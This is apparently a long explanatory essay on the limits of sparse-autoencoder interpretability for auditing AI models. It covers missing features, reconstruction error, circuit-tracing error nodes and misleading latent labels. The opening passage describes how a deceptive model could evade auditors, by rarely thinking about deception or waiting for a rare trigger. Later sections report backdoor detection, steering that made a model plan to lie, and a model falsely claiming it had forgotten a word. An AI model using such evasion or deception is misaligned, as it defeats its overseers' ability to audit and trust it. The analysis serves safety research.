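Hubinger expects such a model to have simple ways of avoiding detection, even if it knows little about the auditors' tools. One is not to think about deception very often. Another is to commit itself to behaving well until something very strange happens, and only then reconsider. Auditors might find that event very hard to simulate. The model could do either without knowing how its own activations encode anything.

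The dictionary would probably still have a latent for deception, and the auditors would see it respond to novels and scam emails. However large the dictionary was, they would not see the model using that latent to plan unless their text included a case of the model doing so.

Inactive features can matter to behaviour on ordinary inputs too. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (October 2026) reported that some features on which a model's refusals depend can be held inactive by other features, and that tools which examine only active features do not detect this. The catalogue may well contain these features, but an auditor who checks only which entries are active will not distinguish a suppressed feature from the thousands that are irrelevant to the prompt.

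### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, object more generally that an SAE learns only from activations, so it is likely to find features of the activations, meaning patterns that help describe them compactly. Auditors want features of the model, meaning the units it uses in its computations. The two can differ because activations also reflect regularities in the data that the model never learned to use.

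In their simplest example, a model computes something from two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In all the data, the pairs happen to lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated. Someone studying the activations would find the curve and might think it important to the model. Something similar happened when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks. The latents had good labels, although the networks had learned nothing.

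In another example, a curve runs through a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents can describe the curve well by assigning each latent a tiny segment. But the model might use only 100 directions, which distinguish points coarsely along most of the curve and very finely in a few crucial parts.

Suppose the curve is 500 units long and each latent covers one unit. The model uses 60 of its 100 directions for 490 units, about 8 units each, and the other 40 for the remaining 10 units, a quarter of a unit each. The dictionary then divides most of the curve about eight times more finely than the model does, but it is four times too coarse in the short stretch that matters most. With 5,000 latents it would be fine enough everywhere, but it would have about 80 entries for each of the model's coarse directions, and an auditor couldn't tell from the dictionary which entries belong together.

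The dictionary doesn't record how later layers use the activations. Apollo's researchers show this with a layer of ten neurons that together approximate the square of a number. The next layer multiplies their outputs by fixed weights and adds them up, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects the result. Only those weights distinguish that direction from the others, so an SAE trained on the ten outputs would probably never find it. Anyone could read the direction off the weights in this small case, but in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, the ten-dimensional spaces overlap and the important directions are much harder to find. The SAE's latents might still look meaningful there, because each would be active mainly when a particular function was in use.

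It is less clear how often this happens in real language models. Steering experiments, such as the one with the Golden Gate Bridge, show that at least some latents affect behaviour as expected from their labels. But the dependence on training text fits Apollo's argument, because the dictionary changes when an auditor trains it on chats instead of web text, while the model's own features stay the same. Paulo and Belrose found the same instability with different random seeds, and concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

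### Broader data

Training on more varied text often solves the first of these problems. Kissane and colleagues recommend domain-specific SAEs when general ones fail, and *Decoding Dark Matter* proposes specialised SAEs to capture rare concepts within a chosen field, but in both cases someone must still choose the field.

Researchers have also tried to recover the missing text from the model itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a scanner that recovers a backdoor's trigger by making the model leak memorised examples from the data that installed it. This works only if the model memorised those examples, and a test on the study's own backdoored model showed only weak signs of memorisation.

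The study proposes a method that doesn't need the trigger. It compares a suspect model with a clean reference model on ordinary text and looks for unusual computation in the difference between them. If this works widely, it weakens the claim that a hidden disposition leaves no trace until its condition occurs, because installing the disposition may also change how the model handles everything else. But auditors need a reference model they know is clean. A company that adapted a model it had bought might be able to use the original, if it trusted the seller. Someone auditing a new model that acquired its disposition during its original training would have no clean version to compare it with.

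### Crosscoders and the model's weights

Tools that use several layers address a different part of the criticism. A crosscoder, for example, can combine a feature's contributions from different layers into one latent. Apollo's researchers list crosscoders and transcoders among possible ways forward.

Neither fully separates the data's patterns from the model's. If a layer rotates a plane in which the data form a curve, the curve remains. A crosscoder trained on activations from both sides of the layer would divide the curve into segments, as an SAE would, even if the model didn't use the curve. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites earlier work in which the sparsity penalty made crosscoders' latent values too small, which made it harder to isolate the features that fine-tuning had added. SAEs trained on the differences between two models' activations did better on Gemma 2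 2B. All these tools learn from a sample of text.

A model's weights determine what it would do with any input, including those nobody has tried. A method that divided the weights into mechanisms would therefore not depend on a sample, and could in principle find a backdoor whose trigger never came up. It could also find the direction that computes a square, and it would not require each mechanism to have its own feature. This is the only one of these replies that deals directly with unseen conditions, but it is much less developed than dictionary learning, partly because a model has far more weights than an activation has numbers.

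The weights alone would still not show what effects a model's behaviour has in the world. Cummins compares this to directions that consist only of left turns, right turns and counts of houses. They lead to a definite address, but nobody can work out which one without a map or walking the route. Similarly, auditors who understood the invoice checker's weights perfectly could learn that it checks long invoices poorly. To learn that this hides one supplier's fraud, they would also have to know who sends the long invoices.

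## What might be hidden in the part the dictionary fails to rebuild?

Auditors can't see a latent that a dictionary lacks, but they can detect the omission by subtracting the rebuilt activation from the original. The remainder contains everything the dictionary left out on that token. Researchers usually report the remainder's average size, but the dictionary can leave out something important even when that average is small.

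The toy SAE from earlier shows why that would be a mistake. It left a remainder of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), with a squared length of 0.36. The activation's squared length is 34.96, so by this measure the SAE captured 99% of it. But latent C was off, and the activation extends 0.2 along C's direction. C makes up only 0.04 of the 0.36, or about 0.1% of the whole activation. The rest of the remainder comes from the sparsity penalty, which pushed A and B down by 0.4 each. An auditor who saw only the remainder's three numbers could not tell a missing feature from two features that the SAE had measured slightly too low.

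### Two ways to measure the remainder

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{fraction unexplained} = \frac{\text{average of } |\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}|^2}{\text{average of } |\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{r}$ the rebuilt version and $\mathbf{m}$ the mean of all the activations. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Templeton and colleagues' three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries each explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

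The unexplained 35% of the variance could contain 350 directions at right angles to one another, each accounting for 0.1%. A common feature could account for that much if it appeared on one token in a hundred and made up a tenth of the activation's squared distance from the mean each time. If the name of the invoice checker's favoured supplier came up once in a million tokens, a feature of the same strength for that name would account for only 0.00001% of the variance. A dictionary that explained 99.99% of the variance could still leave out a thousand such features.

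The second measure is how much worse the model predicts text when it uses the reconstruction. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the rebuilt one, and run the remaining layers. They then compare the resulting loss with the model's normal loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3 nats.

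Gao and colleagues did this with their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. The resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older scale, where 0% is the loss when zeros replace the whole activation and 100% is the normal loss. For example, if the normal loss were 2 nats and zeros raised it to 10, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.14. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare compute because zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the older scale.

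The 10% figure is an average over ordinary text. It doesn't mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of GPT-4's features, and it can't show which abilities or habits disappeared with the remainder. Researchers knew what to look for with the Gaperon backdoor, which makes the model switch to French when a trigger appears in the text. When the model ran on reconstructions from an SAE trained without the trigger, it mostly stopped switching, so much of what connected the trigger to the switch must have been in the remainder.

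### A floor under the error

In the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, the floor $B$, also called the irreducible term, depends only on $k$, the number of latents active per token:

$$B = e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

The table shows the fraction of variance unexplained, calculated from their full formula. The column for 1.2 billion latents is an extrapolation far beyond the size of the dictionaries they trained.

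| Active latents per token | 16 million latents | 1.2 billion latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In a dictionary of 16 million latents with 32 active at a time, two-thirds of the error would remain however many latents were added. Even a dictionary about 70 times larger would therefore leave a quarter of the variance unexplained.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on the error, but their formula fitted the data much better with one. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. The other structure might include features that span more than one dimension. The floor comes from the fitted curve and can't be a strict limit, because a dictionary with an entry for every possible activation would have no error.

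### What the remainder consists of

Chris Olah used "dark matter" for rare features that dictionaries might never find. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used the term for the unexplained variance and looked for patterns in it. They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text.

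First they tried to predict each remainder from the original activation with a linear map, which calculates each number of the prediction as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. They fitted the weights on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest. If a dictionary simply lacks a direction, a linear map can predict the error perfectly. In the toy example, an SAE without C always leaves out the part of the activation along C, and a fixed set of weights can calculate that part. Errors from latents switching on and off are harder to predict this way.

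In the paper's summary figures, the linear map predicted about half of the remainder. The share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs and was lower for larger dictionaries. A second linear formula predicted the remainder's squared length. In the summary figures, it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in that length, and the share ranged from 70% to 95% across SAEs.

The length is predictable if the remainder is a sum of features at nearly right angles. Suppose it contains two such features, with strengths 2 and 3 when present. Its squared length is then 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. We get the same numbers if we multiply the first feature's strength by 2 and the second's by 3, then add the results. The successful prediction is therefore some evidence that much of the remainder consists of ordinary features that the SAE has not learned yet.

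That does not mean anyone has found those features. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, the linear map is a table of about 5.3 million weights. It predicts the remainder's direction but doesn't divide the remainder into features or label them. If fifty features missing from the dictionary shared a region of the activation space, the map could predict their sum perfectly without separating them. Auditors don't need the prediction, since they can calculate the remainder exactly by subtracting the dictionary's reconstruction from the original activation.

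Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they could predict a larger SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The larger SAEs had lower error on average but still did worst on the same tokens. An auditor who uses a larger SAE to check a smaller one should therefore expect it to reconstruct much the same tokens poorly.

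The part of the error that the linear map could not predict is called nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, while the part the map could predict shrank. This was true of individual tokens as well as the average. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though the evidence there is thinner.

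Several tests suggest that the two parts are different. Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict. The researchers suspect that the nonlinear part is mostly error the original SAE introduces when it inaccurately measures the features it has learned.

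If they are right, the nonlinear part should worry auditors less, because it would come from a fault in the tool rather than from hidden features. In their main check, they built artificial activations from an SAE's own latents and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates followed the noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the check failed when they used random directions instead of SAE latents. The method therefore seems to rely on the model's real features resembling SAE latents, which an auditor can't take for granted.

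The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions, wherever it comes from. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

### Are these errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 Small did surprising damage. He replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, then did the same with random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. SAEs seemed to be losing something especially important to the model's predictions.

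The comparison depends on what counts as random. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, found that GPT-2 is unusually insensitive to random changes that are equally likely in every direction. He tried moving activations towards random points with the same mean and pattern of variation as real ones. This method was also flawed, because moving towards another point removes part of the original activation, which has a large effect by itself.

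Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by using the difference between two random activations, neither of them the original, as the baseline. SAE errors then no longer looked unusual. At layer 6, they changed the predictions by nearly the same amount as the baseline perturbations. Lee and Heimersheim also found considerable variation between layers, which they left unexplained. Their account was more careful than that of Engels and colleagues, who later wrote that the effect disappears with a better baseline.

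If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of features. Lee and Heimersheim got almost the same results with real activations as with random ones, so an SAE's error affects the model about as much as a mixture of real features of the same size. The error may not be especially harmful, but auditors can't dismiss it as noise that has no effect on the model.

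### Error nodes in circuit tracing

To check the connections between features, auditors have to follow a computation through many layers, and errors build up along the way. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted several SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B at once. With three, the model's loss was 3.55 nats, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of one in 35. With seven, the loss was 7.83 nats, or about one in 2,500.

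Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by adding the errors back. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of the model's MLP sublayers (the ones that process each token separately) from a sparse set of latents. A version of an 18-layer model that relied on these predictions alone chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For any one prompt, though, they can calculate each prediction's exact error and add it back as a fixed correction, so that the corrected copy gives exactly the original's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

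In the resulting graph, latents influence one another and the output. Each correction appears as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no inputs. Error nodes "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, and have no interpretation. A researcher who traces a latent's causes back to an error node cannot trace them any further.

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph is free of error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents or the prompt's tokens, with more weight on important nodes. In one example graph it was 0.80. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence they can trace all the way from the prompt to the output. For the same graph it was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes.

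The stricter score is lower because losses compound at each step. If a fifth of the input comes from error nodes at every step, researchers can account for 80% of the influence after one step back but only 64% after two. Paths tend to be longer in graphs that use a separate transcoder for each layer. With these transcoders, the same prompt had a completeness of 0.78, almost as high, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Researchers also remove minor nodes to make graphs readable, and typically lose another fifth of the explanation.

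These figures are for ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues also tried a request for harmful software disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, and the latents involved in refusing were visible in the graph. But nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out how the model had recognised the request. They were not very surprised, since the text was so unlike the transcoder's training data. It is still a concern for auditors, because a hidden disposition may well depend on strange input, which the method explains least well.

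A graph with no error nodes could still omit the most important part of a decision, because the method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which of three years the Second World War ended in, the graph showed that the model chose option B because something had marked B as correct. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, since that step ran through attention.

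### Attempts to shrink the error

End-to-end training rewards an SAE for preserving the model's predictions as well as for rebuilding the activations. This works better than ordinary training but takes much more computation, because every training step also runs the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the extra computation is unnecessary. He trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M in the ordinary way and added the goal of preserving predictions only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run.

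The short final stage closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model using the SAE's reconstructions. In most settings it matched or beat full end-to-end training, although it did worse when only 20 latents could be active. Other corrections gave similar gains, but combining them added very little. A tiny adjustment to the SAE in only two directions gave more than half of the benefit.

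Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. Such a small correction can't have added thousands of missing features, so a lower loss is poor evidence that the catalogue of features is more complete. On other tests, some SAEs became better at detecting known concepts with a single latent but worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier.

End-to-end training could also make a hidden disposition harder to find. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors that barely change the model's predictions. In effect, the training moves the error into directions that have little influence on what the model predicts on ordinary text. These could include directions related to a disposition that only a rare trigger activates. If the model carries some trace of that disposition before the trigger appears, the training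 does not reward the SAE for reconstructing it.

Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and trained small additions to the language model's weights so that it worked better with the reconstructions. This closed 30–55% of the gap in loss for the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested. With seven SAEs in Llama at once, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. This may help researchers who want to trace circuits without error nodes. But an auditor would be examining the altered model, and would need a separate argument that the original has the same dispositions.

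Larger dictionaries also reduce the error. As Ameisen and colleagues enlarged their transcoders, the error fell to about 11.5% for the 18-layer model with 10 million latents and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million. Transcoders can be as accurate as SAEs. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that their error was about the same or slightly lower, with equally few latents active.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search that chose the latents for each activation. Unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed. They had more success predicting the nonlinear part from SAEs on earlier sublayers, though these predictions accounted for at most about a tenth of the total error.

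### What a small remainder would show

On a single token, the original and rebuilt activations can differ along any direction by at most the length of the remainder. In the toy example, that length is 0.6, the square root of 0.36. If auditors knew that differences of that size don't affect the later layers, they could safely disregard the remainder on this token without knowing what it contained.

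Such a guarantee requires a much smaller error than the usual scores suggest, because the scores are based on squared error and the remainder's length is the square root of that. If a dictionary leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, the typical remainder is 59% as long as the activation's typical distance from the mean. At 1% unexplained, it is still 10% as long. To shrink the remainder to 1% of that distance, the dictionary would have to explain 99.99% of the variance.

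An average also doesn't limit the error on any particular token. A dictionary could leave 1% of the variance unexplained by rebuilding 99 tokens in 100 perfectly and capturing nothing of the hundredth. Auditors would have to look at the largest remainders instead of the average. That would at least show them which inputs the dictionary handles badly, such as the disguised request for harmful software.

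A dictionary could leave only a tiny remainder on every token and still have the wrong entries, as the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes illustrates. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a similar problem during training. For SAEs trained on a small arithmetic model, the reconstruction error levelled off after about 20 passes through the data, but SAEs with different random seeds kept becoming more alike for over a thousand more passes. Stopping when the error levelled off would have given a largely arbitrary list of features, even though the reconstruction was good.

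A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original model and made the same changes in its corrected copy, which by construction has no error on the unchanged prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they had smaller errors before correction.

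They add that a transcoder with no error on its training text might still have learned a different function from the model's, and have large errors on unfamiliar inputs. The auditors of the invoice checker could then find no remainder on any invoice in their sample, but the first invoice from the favoured supplier could leave a large one.

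## If the list were complete, could an auditor tell which entries are dangerous?

No dictionary has come close to listing every feature in a model. Even with a complete list, auditors would still have to decide which entries make the model dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that they could not, and gives this as the main reason enumerative safety is "doomed from the start".

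### Features are not dangerous in themselves

Segerie imagines an auditor who finds a part of a vision model that responds to guns. The model might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising dangerous objects. An autonomous weapon and an airport scanner could both need a gun detector. He compares features to atoms, because knowing how dangerous each atom is helps little in predicting how dangerous a molecule will be. Caffeine and TNT, for example, both consist of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen.

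He adds that the abilities people fear in a model usually belong to the whole system, such as hacking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in). Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and its users' needs. An assistant that books appointments needs all of these, so removing them would make it worse at its job.

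When a user asks Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the model replies that it cannot help. Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributed to the word "cannot". The largest contribution came from a latent that responds to text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. An auditor would probably mark that latent as one of the most dangerous, but removing it might make the model more likely to answer.

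Segerie also points to vision research, where automatic labelling of neurons has been possible for years but has hardly changed how people make vision systems safer. This is weaker evidence, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and a complete list of features would not have that problem. Segerie also says he deliberately erred towards overly strong claims. An entry can still give auditors a reason to look further, for example if an invoice checker has a latent for one small supplier and none for similar companies. But the entry wouldn't show whether the model was overlooking problems with that supplier's invoices or checking them more carefully.

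### Knowing about lies and telling them

Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning when they reported latents for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy in Sonnet. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying in the real world. For example, a model must be able to produce lies to write a spy's dialogue, even if it never lies to its users.

Some of the labels sound alarming, such as "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "influence / manipulation", but the passages that activate these latents are often mundane. The latent for treacherous turns responds to text about websites that introduce advertising once they dominate a market, and about prosecutors who break a promise after a confession. The one for manipulation responds to advice on getting noticed by the boss. These passages show only that Sonnet represents the concepts of betrayal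 and flattery.

Steering experiments show that Sonnet can also act on this knowledge. When the researchers set a latent for secrecy to five times its highest normal value, Sonnet planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. With a latent for sycophantic praise at the same level, it lavishly complimented someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". But the researchers had forced the model into these states. When they set a latent for hatred to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet produced racist abuse, and they cautioned that it would not necessarily say such things in normal operation.

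To learn whether a model actually lies, auditors have to know when these latents become active in ordinary use and what the model does next. Even then, the labels can mislead them. When users asked Sonnet about itself, latents for dangerous AI, entrapment and ghosts became active. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model might use its concept of harmful AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

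In another test, researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. It claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model of this kind. Just before the false answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Increasing its activation made Sonnet reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. An auditor watching only the entries labelled "deception" might have ignored this one.

### Checking circuits instead of entries

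Templeton and colleagues concluded that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits that involve such latents. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that auditors check which circuits use the deception features. For example, the invoice checker's concept of fraud should influence whether it reports a suspicious invoice, but its concept of concealment should not influence what it tells its client.

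Segerie regards the circuit version as the same idea in other words. But it answers part of his objection, because a gun detector connected to a trigger is much more worrying than a gun detector alone. The harder problem is the number of connections. The largest Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million alive latents, which form 72 trillion pairs. At one minute per pair, one person working full time would need about 600 million years to review them. If a complete dictionary had a billion latents, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. These figures cover a single layer, but circuits run through many. A dangerous combination may also involve more than two features, and the 12 million latents form about 3 × 10²⁰ groups of three.

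Software could discard most of these. Fewer than 300 latents are active on a typical token, so at most about 45,000 pairs are active together on that token. Researchers can narrow the search further by starting from the model's answer and estimating each latent's effect on it. Templeton and colleagues did this for the question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Eight of the ten latents with the largest estimated effects were also among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with only three of the ten most active latents.

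This method explains one answer at a time. To show that a feature for concealment never affects what the model tells its client, auditors would need to examine connections that no test prompt has activated. The model's weights contain those connections, but superposition makes them hard to read because feature directions overlap, so two unrelated features can appear connected even when the model doesn't use the link. Templeton and colleagues were increasingly worried that these interference weights would obstruct the study of circuits. Even if auditors could dismiss all but one in a million feature pairs as interference, 72 million would remain, and many of the weak links they had dismissed might matter in combination.

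They could instead examine only the connections of, say, 100 suspicious latents, which would leave about 1.2 billion pairs for software to sort by strength. But this assumes that any danger involves a suspicious-looking entry. A link from "missing paperwork" to "leave out of the summary" looks like sensible editing, and in most invoice checkers it would be.

### What a latent means depends on how the model uses it

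Auditors who read connections also need to know what the latents at each end mean. Labels usually describe the text that activates a latent. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. One can similarly argue that a latent's meaning depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

Suppose the passages that most strongly activate a latent all mention groups of defendants in court cases. An auditor could reasonably label it "groups of defendants". But in the circuit that chooses between "is" and "are", the latent might only mark the subject as plural, so the label would be misleading there even though it describes the passages accurately. If the latent had other uses, no single label would be right for all of them.

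Sonnet has a latent that activates on the names of functions that add numbers. It also activates on a function that does no adding itself but calls another function that does. When Templeton and colleagues activated the latent in code that involved no addition, the model treated the code as if it added numbers. The latent therefore seems to represent addition itself, which a label such as "names of addition functions" would miss.

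The effects of some latents would be very hard to guess from the text that activates them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes latents for narrative that bring out a model's assistant persona when researchers steer them in the negative direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect of steering varied with the input and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. It proposes measuring how consistent a latent's effect is across contexts. For latents with inconsistent effects, an auditor would need a description for each context instead of one label, which would lengthen an already long list.

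### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can also be wrong about when a latent is active. In its July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic distinguished two measures. Specificity is the chance that a concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity is the chance that the latent is active when the concept is present. (Statisticians usually call these precision and recall.)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages involve concealment, and a latent labelled "concealment" is active in 20 passages, 19 of which involve it. The label is then correct for 95% of the passages where the latent is active, but the latent detects only 19% of the passages that involve concealment. An auditor can be fairly sure that a text involves concealment when the latent is active, but learns very little when it is inactive. To rule out danger, the auditor would need to be able to rely on the latent's inactivity as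 evidence that concealment is absent.

Researchers had mostly measured specificity, because it only requires looking at passages where the latent is active. Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of passages that contain the concept. To get one, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a concept's relevance to each of 160,000 text snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. They kept the snippets rated at least 9 and checked whether the latent was active anywhere in each one.

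They tested the four latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples, but found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to assess that latent. The other three, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, did not activate on most snippets about their supposed subjects. For example, the brain-science latent did not activate on a passage about how nerve fibres grow in the central nervous system, nor did the tourism latent on a description of Angkor Wat.

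Other latents were more sensitive but often less specific. The latent active in the most brain-science snippets seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people. The researchers could not interpret the most sensitive latent for transit infrastructure. A latent for the history of tourist attractions did best. It was active in every tourism snippet rated at least 9, but not in every snippet rated slightly lower.

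Several latents may cover a broad subject together. The researchers found one that responds near the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent is off. But they could not explain all the clear examples by combining latents they understood. Some of the gaps may come from missing features, which a complete list would fix. The other gaps would remain, and auditors would have to find every latent that contributes to a concept before they could treat the concept's absence as reassuring.

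In August 2024, Anthropic described two tests of whether labels and examples capture these differences. The first addresses a common problem: a "flower" latent responds to one kind of flower and not another. A language model writes pairs of sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one contains a given concept. The roughly 100 concepts include photosynthesis, gaslighting and one person deceiving another. Claude then reads passages that activate a latent and predicts which sentence in a pair will activate it. In the second test, Claude reads the strongest examples for each of two latents and predicts which latent another passage is more likely to activate. This is difficult when a dictionary has clusters of latents that seem to mean the same thing but respond in different contexts.

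The researchers used these tests to compare SAE designs on a medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 260,000 latents. Newer designs did better than the standard one, but the tests were too coarse to rank the newer designs. An auditor would have the harder task of distinguishing individual latents. All such methods also rely on the AI model doing the labelling and rating to be trustworthy.

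### Latents that never activate for their feature

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports an extreme case of low sensitivity. Bal built a toy model with 8 dimensions, which learned to represent 22 of its 32 features well, and trained an SAE on its activations. By the usual test, the SAE had found all 22, because each had a latent pointing along nearly the same line. But two of those latents never became active in 500 samples that contained their feature.

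The cause was superposition, with some of the toy model's features paired in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one latent for each such line, and because its latents cannot be negative, that latent could respond to only one of the two features. Bal could still switch on the other feature by manually setting the latent to a negative value. In one case, this moved the intended feature 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. An auditor could therefore use the latent to control a feature that the latent could never detect.

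In a deliberately worse SAE, 17 of the 22 latents never activated for their supposed features. In his abstract, Bal describes these as 77% of the features that passed the usual test, but only one of the 17 had passed it. In a later run, 3 of 18 properly matched latents were inactive. He also checked 83 concepts in a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 had a good enough match, even by a looser standard, and one of those 7 matched latents never activated. These samples are too small to show how common the problem is in real models.

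### Latents that the model barely uses

A latent can also respond reliably and still have almost no effect. Templeton and colleagues recognised that this was possible in principle, which is one reason they relied on steering. But steering often sets a latent far above its normal values, so it can produce effects the model would not produce by itself.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when the model doesn't recognise a person, film or other named thing. On 400 questions about unfamiliar things, strong steering raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the latent to a high value within its normal range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. The effect of strong steering therefore may not show that Gemma uses the latent to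 decide when to admit ignorance.

They then paired questions about familiar and unfamiliar things. Gemma declined the unfamiliar ones 27.7 percentage points more often. If the latent caused this difference, copying its value from each unfamiliar question to the matching familiar one should make Gemma decline both about equally often. Copying the value reproduced only 12% of the difference, or about 3 points, and even that could have been due to chance.

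A related latent responds to things the model does know. Gemma answers questions about a video game more accurately when they use a familiar name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, instead of "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs of names, the familiar name improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the familiar name to the unfamiliar one improved it by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value had no measurable effect, so the information that improved accuracy was elsewhere in the activation.

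The same method can detect features that a model does use. In a small Pythia model, a set of 147 latents helps match verbs to singular or plural subjects. Copying all their values from one kind of sentence to the other reproduced about 95% of the natural difference in the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. This effect came from changing a large group of latents together, which is another reason not to judge entries one at a time.

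Changing single latents also had little effect in a larger experiment on multiple-choice questions. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that latents in two Gemma 3 models could help predict wrong answers. Given one wrong and one right answer, a classifier based on the latents gave the wrong one the higher error score about 72% of the time. They then selected 55 latents, leaving out those that mainly tracked things like prompt format, and changed them one at a time. Changing them on the words of the question or the answer options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen latents. The direction of the effects was also unstable when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

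AI systems that search dictionaries have the same difficulty. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents found latents that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these latents could steer the model reliably. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) warns that one latent can be more strongly associated with a behaviour than another but affect it less.

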